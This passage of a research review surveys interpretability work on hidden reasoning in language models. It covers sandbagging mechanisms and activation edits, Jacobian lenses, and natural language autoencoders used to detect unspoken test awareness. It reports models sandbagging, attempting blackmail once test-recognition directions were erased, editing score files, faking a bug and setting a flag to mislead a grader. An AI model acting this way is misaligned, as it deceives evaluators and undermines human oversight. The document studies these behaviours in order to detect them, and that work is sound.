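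Suppressing the right answer isn't specific to sandbagging, since Datta and colleagues also attribute ordinary miscounting to late MLPs. The suppression here points to sandbagging because it depends on the evaluation. But the fine-tuning rewarded this behaviour, so the circuit could be a conditioned response with no intent to mislead.

The roles of attention and MLPs are also uncertain. *Routing Subspaces* (2026) examines another Gemma-2-2B model fine-tuned to sandbag. Replacing its attention outputs at layers 14 to 17 with those of the original model recovered 94 per cent of the lost accuracy, while replacing the MLP outputs at the same layers recovered 41 per cent. The two studies are compatible if attention carries the information that the model is being evaluated and the MLPs respond to it, because blocking that information would also stop the MLPs from responding. But the fine-tuning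 in *Routing Subspaces* adjusted only attention weights, which made a large role for attention likely, so the mechanism that researchers find may partly depend on how they trained the model.

### An early signal and a later choice

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) proposes a different mechanism for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In this account, early layers encode an intent to sandbag along one direction in the residual stream, and a later layer uses this signal and the question to determine the answer.

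To find the direction at layer $\ell$, they subtract the average vector under sandbagging from the average vector under honest answering, then scale the result to length 1:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{sandbag}}}{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{sandbag}} \rVert}$$

They then run the sandbagging model and reset its position along this direction to the honest average, leaving everything else in the vector unchanged:

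$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \left(\bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}}\cdot v_\ell - h_\ell\cdot v_\ell\right)v_\ell$$

The honest average is the same number for every question, so the edit can't supply the answer to any particular question, whereas copying a whole vector from near the output can.

If the proposed mechanism is right, the edit should work only after the last early layer has written the signal and before the later layer reads it. The early layers would overwrite an edit made too soon, and an edit made too late would come after the choice. Tan and colleagues measure how much of the lost accuracy an edit recovers, and count 70 per cent or more as a success. For example, a model that scores 90 per cent when honest, 10 per cent when sandbagging and 82 per cent after the edit has recovered 90 per cent of the lost accuracy.

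The researchers edited a single layer in models that sandbagged because of a prompt, a password lock or reinforcement learning (training by reward). The edit succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 per cent on questions they had not used to choose the layer. When they kept the same layers but switched to another set of science questions, 25 runs succeeded and the median fell to 82 per cent. The layer that wrote the signal most strongly was a good predictor of where the edit would work best, with a correlation of 0.84.

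Some of the failures also fit the account. One Qwen model was still writing the signal at layer 26, after it had apparently begun to commit at layer 24. Editing one layer recovered only 44 per cent of the lost accuracy, while editing all the layers in the upper two thirds of the network recovered 95 per cent. Editing a single layer failed in all 15 models tested that had undergone circuit breaking, training that here pushed the whole internal state away from its original values whenever the password was absent.

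The timing is less clear in the individual results. In 13 of the 28 successful runs, an edit still recovered at least 70 per cent at some layer after the estimated commitment. Either the estimate is imprecise or the first commitment isn't final.

The direction also may not represent intent, because it captures any average difference between the two conditions, which could include the presence of a password. In *Activation Flow* (2026), Tan, Le and Williams-King built a different vector from 40 questions with known answers, without any honest runs. Adding it raised average accuracy across six sandbagging models from 5 to 85 per cent on new questions, compared with 92 per cent for the honest models. Yet this vector was nearly perpendicular to the honest direction, with a typical cosine of 0.05. An edit can therefore restore an ability without identifying the signal the model uses to suppress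 it.

All of these models are fairly small, but Niyigaba and colleagues prompted four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to sandbag. They linked attention heads whose activity varied together across questions, and found that heads had fewer links within their own groups when the models sandbagged. Zeroing the heads that lost the most links recovered more accuracy than zeroing random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Attention heads evidently contribute to sandbagging in larger models too, but the experiment doesn't show whether those models form the right answer first.

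### What a lens should find

A toy example shows why the two mechanisms could look different through a lens. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, with evidence worth 3, 1, 0 and −1 respectively, and A is correct.

Under the first mechanism, the middle layers give A the highest score, 3, and give B a score of 1. A late MLP then subtracts 5 from A, leaving it at −2, so B wins. A lens should show A, the right answer, leading in the middle layers and B overtaking it late.

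Under the second mechanism, the model carries a signal $s$, which is 1 when it is honest and −1 when it is sandbagging. The later layer multiplies the evidence by $s$ to produce the scores. With $s=-1$, the scores for A, B, C and D are −3, −1, 0 and 1, so D's is the highest. Before that layer, there are no scores for the lens to read. The right answer, A, therefore never ranks first, but resetting $s$ to 1 before the multiplication makes the model choose it.

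In both versions, the model uses information about the right answer to avoid it. A score far below chance is therefore evidence that the model has this information, but not that it formed a midway prediction and overrode it. The first version picks the most plausible wrong answer and the second picks the least plausible, a difference researchers could check for without a lens.

The published evidence for the first mechanism includes logit-lens readings across Gemma's layers. Tan and colleagues do not test the inference that, under the second mechanism, no right answer appears midway. They estimate when the model commits to an answer by checking when vectors from different questions begin to cluster by the letter the model will give. That letter is usually wrong, so the method could miss an earlier lead for the right one.

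Three of the password-locked Mistral models may be exceptions. The edit worked only between layers 27 and 30 of 32, although the vectors had begun to cluster by layer 16 or 19. If the models derived each wrong letter from the right one (for example, by always giving the next letter in the alphabet), the early clusters could reflect the right answer, which the last layers then changed. A lens might show a late switch from the right answer to the wrong one in these models.

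Even a clear rise and fall in the correct answer's probability across layers would not establish sandbagging, because the same pattern can appear when a model is following an instruction outside any test. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applied the logit lens to a 28-layer model that had been told not to use a certain word. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model followed the instruction, but kept rising when it used the word anyway.

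### Claude and harmful questions

The most direct test of a late flip in a commercial model comes from Anthropic. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the level of guessing. The model gave wrong answers without openly refusing.

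The model still seemed to represent which option was correct. An internal feature associated with correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 per cent of cases. The researchers then tested whether attention heads still selected the right option and a later component reversed the choice. The heads often attended to the wrong option in the first place, which the researchers conclude rules out a late reversal. Weakening a single feature, normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

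Goel and colleagues present this as preliminary work, and withholding help from a dangerous user is different from hiding an ability from an evaluator. Still, a search for late flips would probably miss this case of hidden knowledge, because the information about the right answer stays at the option's position, while a lens at the last position would mostly show the option the heads selected.

### Failing by position

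A model may also do badly without using the right answer at all. Cacioli (2026) tested for this in *Below-Chance Blindness* with a method psychologists use to detect faked impairments. The method looks for scores well below chance, which was 10 per cent here because each question had ten options.

Cacioli told three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters to underperform on 2,000 exam questions. None scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring certain positions in the list of answers, choosing E or F 58 per cent of the time. As a result, its accuracy on physics questions where E was correct rose by 33 points when it was told to underperform.

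The order of the options might have caused this, so Cacioli rotated them in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama chose E about half the time both before and after the rotation. After the rotation, it was right 72 per cent of the time when the answer was E and 4 per cent of the time when the answer was A. A model that ignored the content completely would have been right about half the time when the answer was E, so Llama may still have slightly favoured the correct answer rather than avoided it.

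The preference does not fully determine individual answers. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37 per cent of questions, below the 50 per cent that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence that the model was following position. The result also comes from one model and one prompt.

Reinforcement learning can produce an even cruder strategy, which is to give the same letter to every question. Of the 15 models that Tan and colleagues trained this way, 10 did this when sandbagging. On four-option questions, this gives a wrong answer about three quarters of the time, which was enough to earn most of the reward. Resetting the honest value at one layer still restored the ability in nine of the ten. These models kept the ability but did not use it to answer, so there is little reason to expect a suppressed answer in their middle layers.

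The wording of the instruction seems to matter a lot. When Cacioli asked for the answer "least likely" to be correct, accuracy fell to between 2 and 12 per cent in Qwen and between 3 and 8 per cent in Phi. Tan and colleagues explicitly asked for a wrong answer, and their three models scored 2, 7 and 14 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Their questions were also easier, which may have helped the models identify the answers to avoid. Asking a model to underperform is vaguer than either request and leaves it free to use a shortcut.

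### Detecting sandbagging

A model can sandbag without its intermediate predictions flipping late to a wrong answer, so researchers have tried other signals. The simplest is the model's written reasoning, if it produces any before answering. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 answers that were correct under an ordinary prompt and wrong under a prompt designed to induce sandbagging. In 99.3 per cent of them, the written reasoning showed signs of sandbagging, and replacing it with reasoning from the ordinary prompt restored the right answer. When the written reasoning already leads to the wrong answer, a lens applied at the final answer might find no conflict between the intermediate predictions and the output.

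In one small experiment, probes separated prompts that encourage sandbagging from ordinary ones with 90 to 96 per cent accuracy. They worked best at layer 4 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B. A probe trained on Gemma reached only 60 per cent on Qwen, and one trained on Qwen did no better than chance on Gemma. One of the sandbagging prompts said that deployment depended on not appearing too capable, while its ordinary counterpart said that the user was just curious. A probe could tell these apart by their wording, and one that works best as early as layer 4 is unlikely to be detecting an answer the model is hiding.

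Another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, found little connection between awareness of a test and sandbagging on it. A direction in the model's activations distinguished test-like prompts from others with an AUROC of about 0.81 on held-out wordings, but predicted which questions the model would sandbag with an AUROC of only 0.54, close to chance. Steering the model along this direction changed accuracy no more than steering it along random directions, though the steering was weak.

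The labels in that experiment were uncertain. One set came from comparing the model's answers with those it gave when asked to be honest. The other came from noise injection, in which researchers add small random changes to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can reveal abilities a model is hiding, because it can disrupt the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact. The two sets of labels agreed on only 82 of 153 questions, so errors in the labels may explain part of the probe's failure. If sandbagging lowers performance in general, it may not happen on a fixed set of questions.

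A detector that reads text can also learn to recognise which model wrote it instead of detecting sandbagging. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Their detector identified 89 per cent of sandbagging cases in a mixture of text from different models, but only 2 per cent when the honest and sandbagging text came from the same model.

Taylor and colleagues ran a more realistic test as an auditing game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B and three benign models. The other team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. After 160 person-hours of work that included reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying deception probes, it classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones. The probes correctly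 indicated sandbagging in one model but also gave false alarms.

The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, after which it had classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but sometimes improved the benign ones too. Evaluators can therefore use such training to measure what a model can do, even when they can't tell from the improvement whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning.

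## Unspoken concepts in the middle layers of Claude models

In most of the cases so far, the middle layers held an answer that competed with the one the model gave. They can also hold concepts that were never candidate answers, such as a step in a calculation or the suspicion that a conversation is staged. If a model recognises a safety test without saying so, its good behaviour in the test may not predict how it behaves in real use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses the Jacobian lens to search for such concepts in Claude models. The lens lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say, now or later.

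### Steps on the way to an answer

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. Under the lens, 21 ranked first about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching showed that the calculation depended on these numbers at the same depths. Like "spider" before "eight", 21 and 42 were intermediate steps rather than rejected answers.

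A model can also calculate while it writes about something else. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

To find out whether the model uses such concepts, they swapped one lens direction for another and left the rest of the activation unchanged. On a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new step in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" might already contain some "six", in which case the swap would simply insert a new answer. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about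 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which counts against this explanation.

In another experiment, the researchers derived a vector for each unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step in different ways. They split each vector into a part that 25 lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens directions fixed. This strongly supports premise 2, that the model uses what the lens reads.

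Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few lens directions can express. They compare it to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use at once. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic, who differ on how far the comparison holds. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark, but note that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the workspace in a brain. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes no strong position on the analogy. He is persuaded of the narrower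 claim that models store intermediate results in some such space, which is enough for the search for hidden cognition, and he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B.

### Removing the recognition of a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests gives a model a chance to commit blackmail. The model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never does.

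Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, before it had written anything. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared at the messages about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. These words do not show that the model meant to blackmail anyone, since a person reading the same emails would probably think of leverage too. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests the model had recognised the story as invented.

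The researchers then tested whether this recognition affected what the model did. They chose 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "testing", and erased their directions from the middle layers at every position. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the erasure. With it, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent), up from none. In most of the other edited runs, it still declined on ethical grounds.

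Nanda's commentary raises an objection to experiments of this kind. Erasing the direction for a word affects both whether the model thinks the word and whether it says it. Sonnet 4.5 reasons in writing before it acts, and it reads what it has written as it continues. If the erasure makes it harder to write "this is a test", the model might behave differently because that sentence is missing from its reasoning, even if its internal recognition of the test had no direct effect on its behavior.

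Nanda nevertheless expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. A rough calculation supports this. About 52 of the 180 unedited runs contained no such statement. If leaving out the statement were enough to produce blackmail at the 7 per cent rate of the edited runs, the chance of seeing none in 52 runs would be

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{13}{180}\right)^{52} \approx 0.02$$

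The calculation treats the runs as independent, although they share six prompts. The silent runs may also have differed in other ways. A cleaner test would prevent the model from writing the 28 tokens without changing its middle layers.

On either account, the model held back partly because it treated the scenario as a test. The unedited model openly described the scenario as a test in most runs, so this isn't evidence of concealment.

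### Words that suggest intent

Some striking readings come from sessions in which the model actually behaved dishonestly. In one evaluation during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided on the edit. In another session, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one to report as a discovery. "Panic" appeared where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception.

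These readings help to rule out an honest mistake, because the model seems to have represented the bug as fake while adding it. They are weaker evidence of motive, because "manipulation" is also an ordinary term for processing data, and "fake" would describe the bug accurately whatever the reason for adding it. Most of the evidence of deception comes from what the model did. The researchers also found these examples by reading lens output by hand, so the examples don't establish how often the same words appear in honest sessions.

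Lens readings can also suggest why a model left something out. An auditing program gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability research. The lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" as the model processed the fabricated results. The model had apparently taken them for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model), which would justify ignoring them but not inventing other results.

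Gurnee and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using a model that earlier work had deliberately made untrustworthy. It was trained first on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit-card numbers, and made each reply begin with "I". At that word, the lens often showed terms such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud". The lens showed almost no such terms in a version of the model without this training.

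However, the words were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. They may reflect that earlier training rather than a plan to sabotage the function the model was about to write. The same doubt applies to a second model, which had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that score its replies and to conceal this. Under the Jacobian lens, "reward" and "bias" appeared in this model even when a user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared in a baseline model, and neither appeared in the trained model under the logit lens. An auditor could use such readings to notice that a model has had unusual training, even if they don't show what it intends on a particular prompt.

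One experiment found something closer to an unspoken objection. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases, but the lens strongly showed "BUT" just after the forced choice. The word appeared much more weakly when the researchers forced the preferred option or a factual error, so it wasn't just a reaction to forced text. However, the model was not misleading anyone on its own initiative, because the researchers had imposed the choice.

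### What the lens can miss

Because the lens can show only single tokens, "prompt injection" appears as two words, and a plan with no short name may not appear in a recognisable form. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove this restriction by deriving a direction from the text of a whole phrase and comparing it with the activation. But even a list of longer phrases would not show how the concepts relate. For example, a reading that contains "user", "trick" and "assistant" could reflect a plan to trick the user or a suspicion that the user is tricking the model.

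The J-space also captures only part of an activation, at most a tenth of its variance at any layer. Much of the rest seems to support routine processing. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was working on a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

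In a similar test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires counting the characters so far. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the count. So the model had been using information that the lens didn't reveal.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could bypass the J-space in the same way if training had reinforced it enough, so the absence of suspicious words is weak evidence of honesty. Nanda also expects false alarms, and thinks the lens will be most useful for suggesting hypotheses that auditors can test by other means.

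### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers record an activation $h$ from one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.
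2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of a word's input vector and writes a description $z$, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the description, without access to $h$, and outputs a vector $R(z)$.
4. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

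$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description earns more reward the smaller the reconstruction error it leads to. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

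This objective does not require readable English, because a private code would work just as well if the reconstructor could decode it. To prevent such a code, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction, so the two copies do not seem to rely on a hidden code.

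The descriptions often contain false details. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

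Editing a description can change what the model does. Opus 4.6 rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "rabbit", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and altered related words to match. They rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

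Anthropic used the method in the pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used them anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The method's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output never mentioned this idea.

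The descriptions can also make an apparent deception look less deliberate. In a test with a rigged calculator that returned 492, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. In a similar session, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned its wrong result. An auditor who saw only that word could easily have mistaken it for a plan to deceive, but Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

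### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the autoencoder to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated a description at each token, and had another language model judge whether the description showed awareness of an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its descriptions did.

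Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports unspoken awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude's website.

Counting a transcript after a single positive description makes the measure very sensitive. If descriptions were wrongly positive only 0.6 per cent of the time, independently of one another, 26 per cent of transcripts would still count:

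$$1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 0.26$$

Random errors cannot explain the whole pattern, because the same rule flagged very few real conversations. But errors could be more common on text that looks like a benchmark. The descriptions counted as showing awareness include "Consistent with swebench task format" and a reference to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A model could recognise a familiar format without suspecting that someone is watching. The method flagged two sessions in a sample of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

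Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure responds to changes that should affect that suspicion. They steered the model towards or away from treating the conversation as a test, and rewrote prompts to look more like real use. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, even in transcripts where the model almost never mentioned a test.

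Gurnee and colleagues then repeated these checks with a simple Jacobian-lens score based on how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared. Rewriting the prompts lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. The score also distinguished tokens the autoencoder had flagged from other tokens, with an AUROC of 0.853. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods work so differently, but it doesn't show that either measures suspicion, since both might respond to artificial wording.

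### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. They imagine a description with two parts, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction score. Distinguishing the original second part from its false replacement would require changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour.

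Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. But false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the right topic. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's own reasoning.

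*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. The method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying those activations. Descriptions can therefore identify activations with high accuracy and still convey less of their content than probes can extract.

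For test awareness, the objection is that the checks show only that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. That could be a belief about being tested, or a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour, such as planning a rhyme, and hardest for hidden objectives, where auditors need them most. The blackmail experiment partly provides the intervention they ask for, because erasing test-related directions changed the model's behaviour. But it used the Jacobian lens on Sonnet 4.5, so it can't confirm the autoencoder's figures for Opus 4.6.

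The verbaliser may also add inferences of its own. It is a full language model, and an activation carries a good deal of information about the preceding text, so the verbaliser could infer that the text comes from a benchmark even if the model under study had not. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses a related problem, text inversion, in which a verbaliser mainly reconstructs the text around an activation.

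The same study ran a better check, using models whose secret was known. It applied autoencoders to 12 models trained to keep a Taboo word secret. The verbalisers were trained only on the original models, before the secret was added, but their descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. The verbalisers can't have copied the word, because it doesn't appear in the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints, since guessing often worked in the earlier Taboo experiments.

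In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a verbaliser to describe the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. If both models read the same text, the effects of any hints in it should largely cancel, so the word is more likely to come from what the Taboo model learned. This supports using the descriptions to find a secret, but doesn't test whether they can accurately explain how the model uses the secret or why it keeps it.

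## Answers settled before the written reasoning ends

The gaps described so far are mostly between layers, within a single pass through the network. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of it comes from its own pass. Researchers can therefore test what the model would answer after, say, 50 or 500 tokens and compare that with the text so far. Sometimes the answer has already settled while the model is still weighing the options in writing.

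In a gap across layers, the final answer replaces a different intermediate one. The early answer in a gap across tokens is usually also the final answer, but the text written after the model has reached it still reads as if the model were undecided.

### Two ways to date an answer

In forced answering, researchers cut the reasoning off at some point, insert the marker that normally ends it, add the opening words of an answer and let the model complete it. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the answer develops. Researchers can instead use a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations up to a given point in the reasoning.

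A forced answer shows what the model can answer from that point, but this may include work the model does only because it has to answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models continue reasoning in the answer section when cut off very early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by allowing only a single token, although the model still gets a few extra passes while it processes the inserted text. A probe doesn't require the model to answer, but it can pick up information the model isn't using. Agreement between the two methods is therefore better evidence than either alone.

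Boppana and colleagues predicted the final answers of the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far. On four-option questions, its accuracy averaged 88 per cent across the reasoning, compared with only 32 per cent for a linear probe on one token's activation. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28 per cent, but this is a weak check, because a probe cannot learn anything from random labels that would help on new questions.

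Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, report a better check, using a similar probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent of the time, so the probe was evidently not solving the questions itself.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tested two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on the exam questions of MMLU and the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Alongside the probe and forced answers, they used a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and named the option that reasoning seemed to point to. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question itself and allowed it to reply "N/A".

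On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved together.

To measure this, the researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 80 to 100 per cent over the reasoning and the monitor's from 20 to 100 per cent. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and the difference, 0.6, is the "performativity" rate. A rate near zero means the model's answer and the written evidence for it developed at the same pace.

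| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap almost disappears on hard questions in DeepSeek-R1, but about half of it remains in GPT-OSS. The probe's GPQA-Diamond figures are also less certain, because the researchers trained it on MMLU. On GPQA-Diamond, it averaged 68 per cent accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 51 per cent for GPT-OSS.

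Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model has to work out many of the answers that a large model can recall while reading the question.

On some tasks, models rarely settle on the correct answer early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 5 per cent of the answers that ended up correct were already correct after the first step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in arithmetic, the answer a model gave when asked usually did not become consistently correct until near the end of the reasoning.

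### Written second thoughts

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If they did this just as often when their answer was never in doubt, the phrases would not be a sign of real doubt. Boppana and colleagues identified the MMLU responses in which the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90 per cent throughout. For DeepSeek-R1, these were 215 of 522 responses, and they contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. The figures for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096.

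According to the paper's abstract, second thoughts occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The counts support a weaker claim, since second thoughts were about half as common in the confident responses. Easy questions could also produce both high confidence and few second thoughts, without one causing the other.

The timing is even less clear. When DeepSeek-R1 answered MMLU questions, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a sharp change in the probe's prediction, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations seemed to come before the changes, and the results varied with the size of the window. In one clear case, DeepSeek-R1 favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, then wrote at step 38 that the question was about Python 3, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed.

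### Brief flips and lasting changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B to give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32 per cent of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

Many changes last only a sentence or two. The researchers count a transient flip when the model leaves an answer and returns to it within a few steps. They found about three per response overall, with averages ranging from 1.0 to 2.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 3.4 to 5.8 on numerical questions. A sentence that discusses option B may be enough to briefly make B the forced answer.

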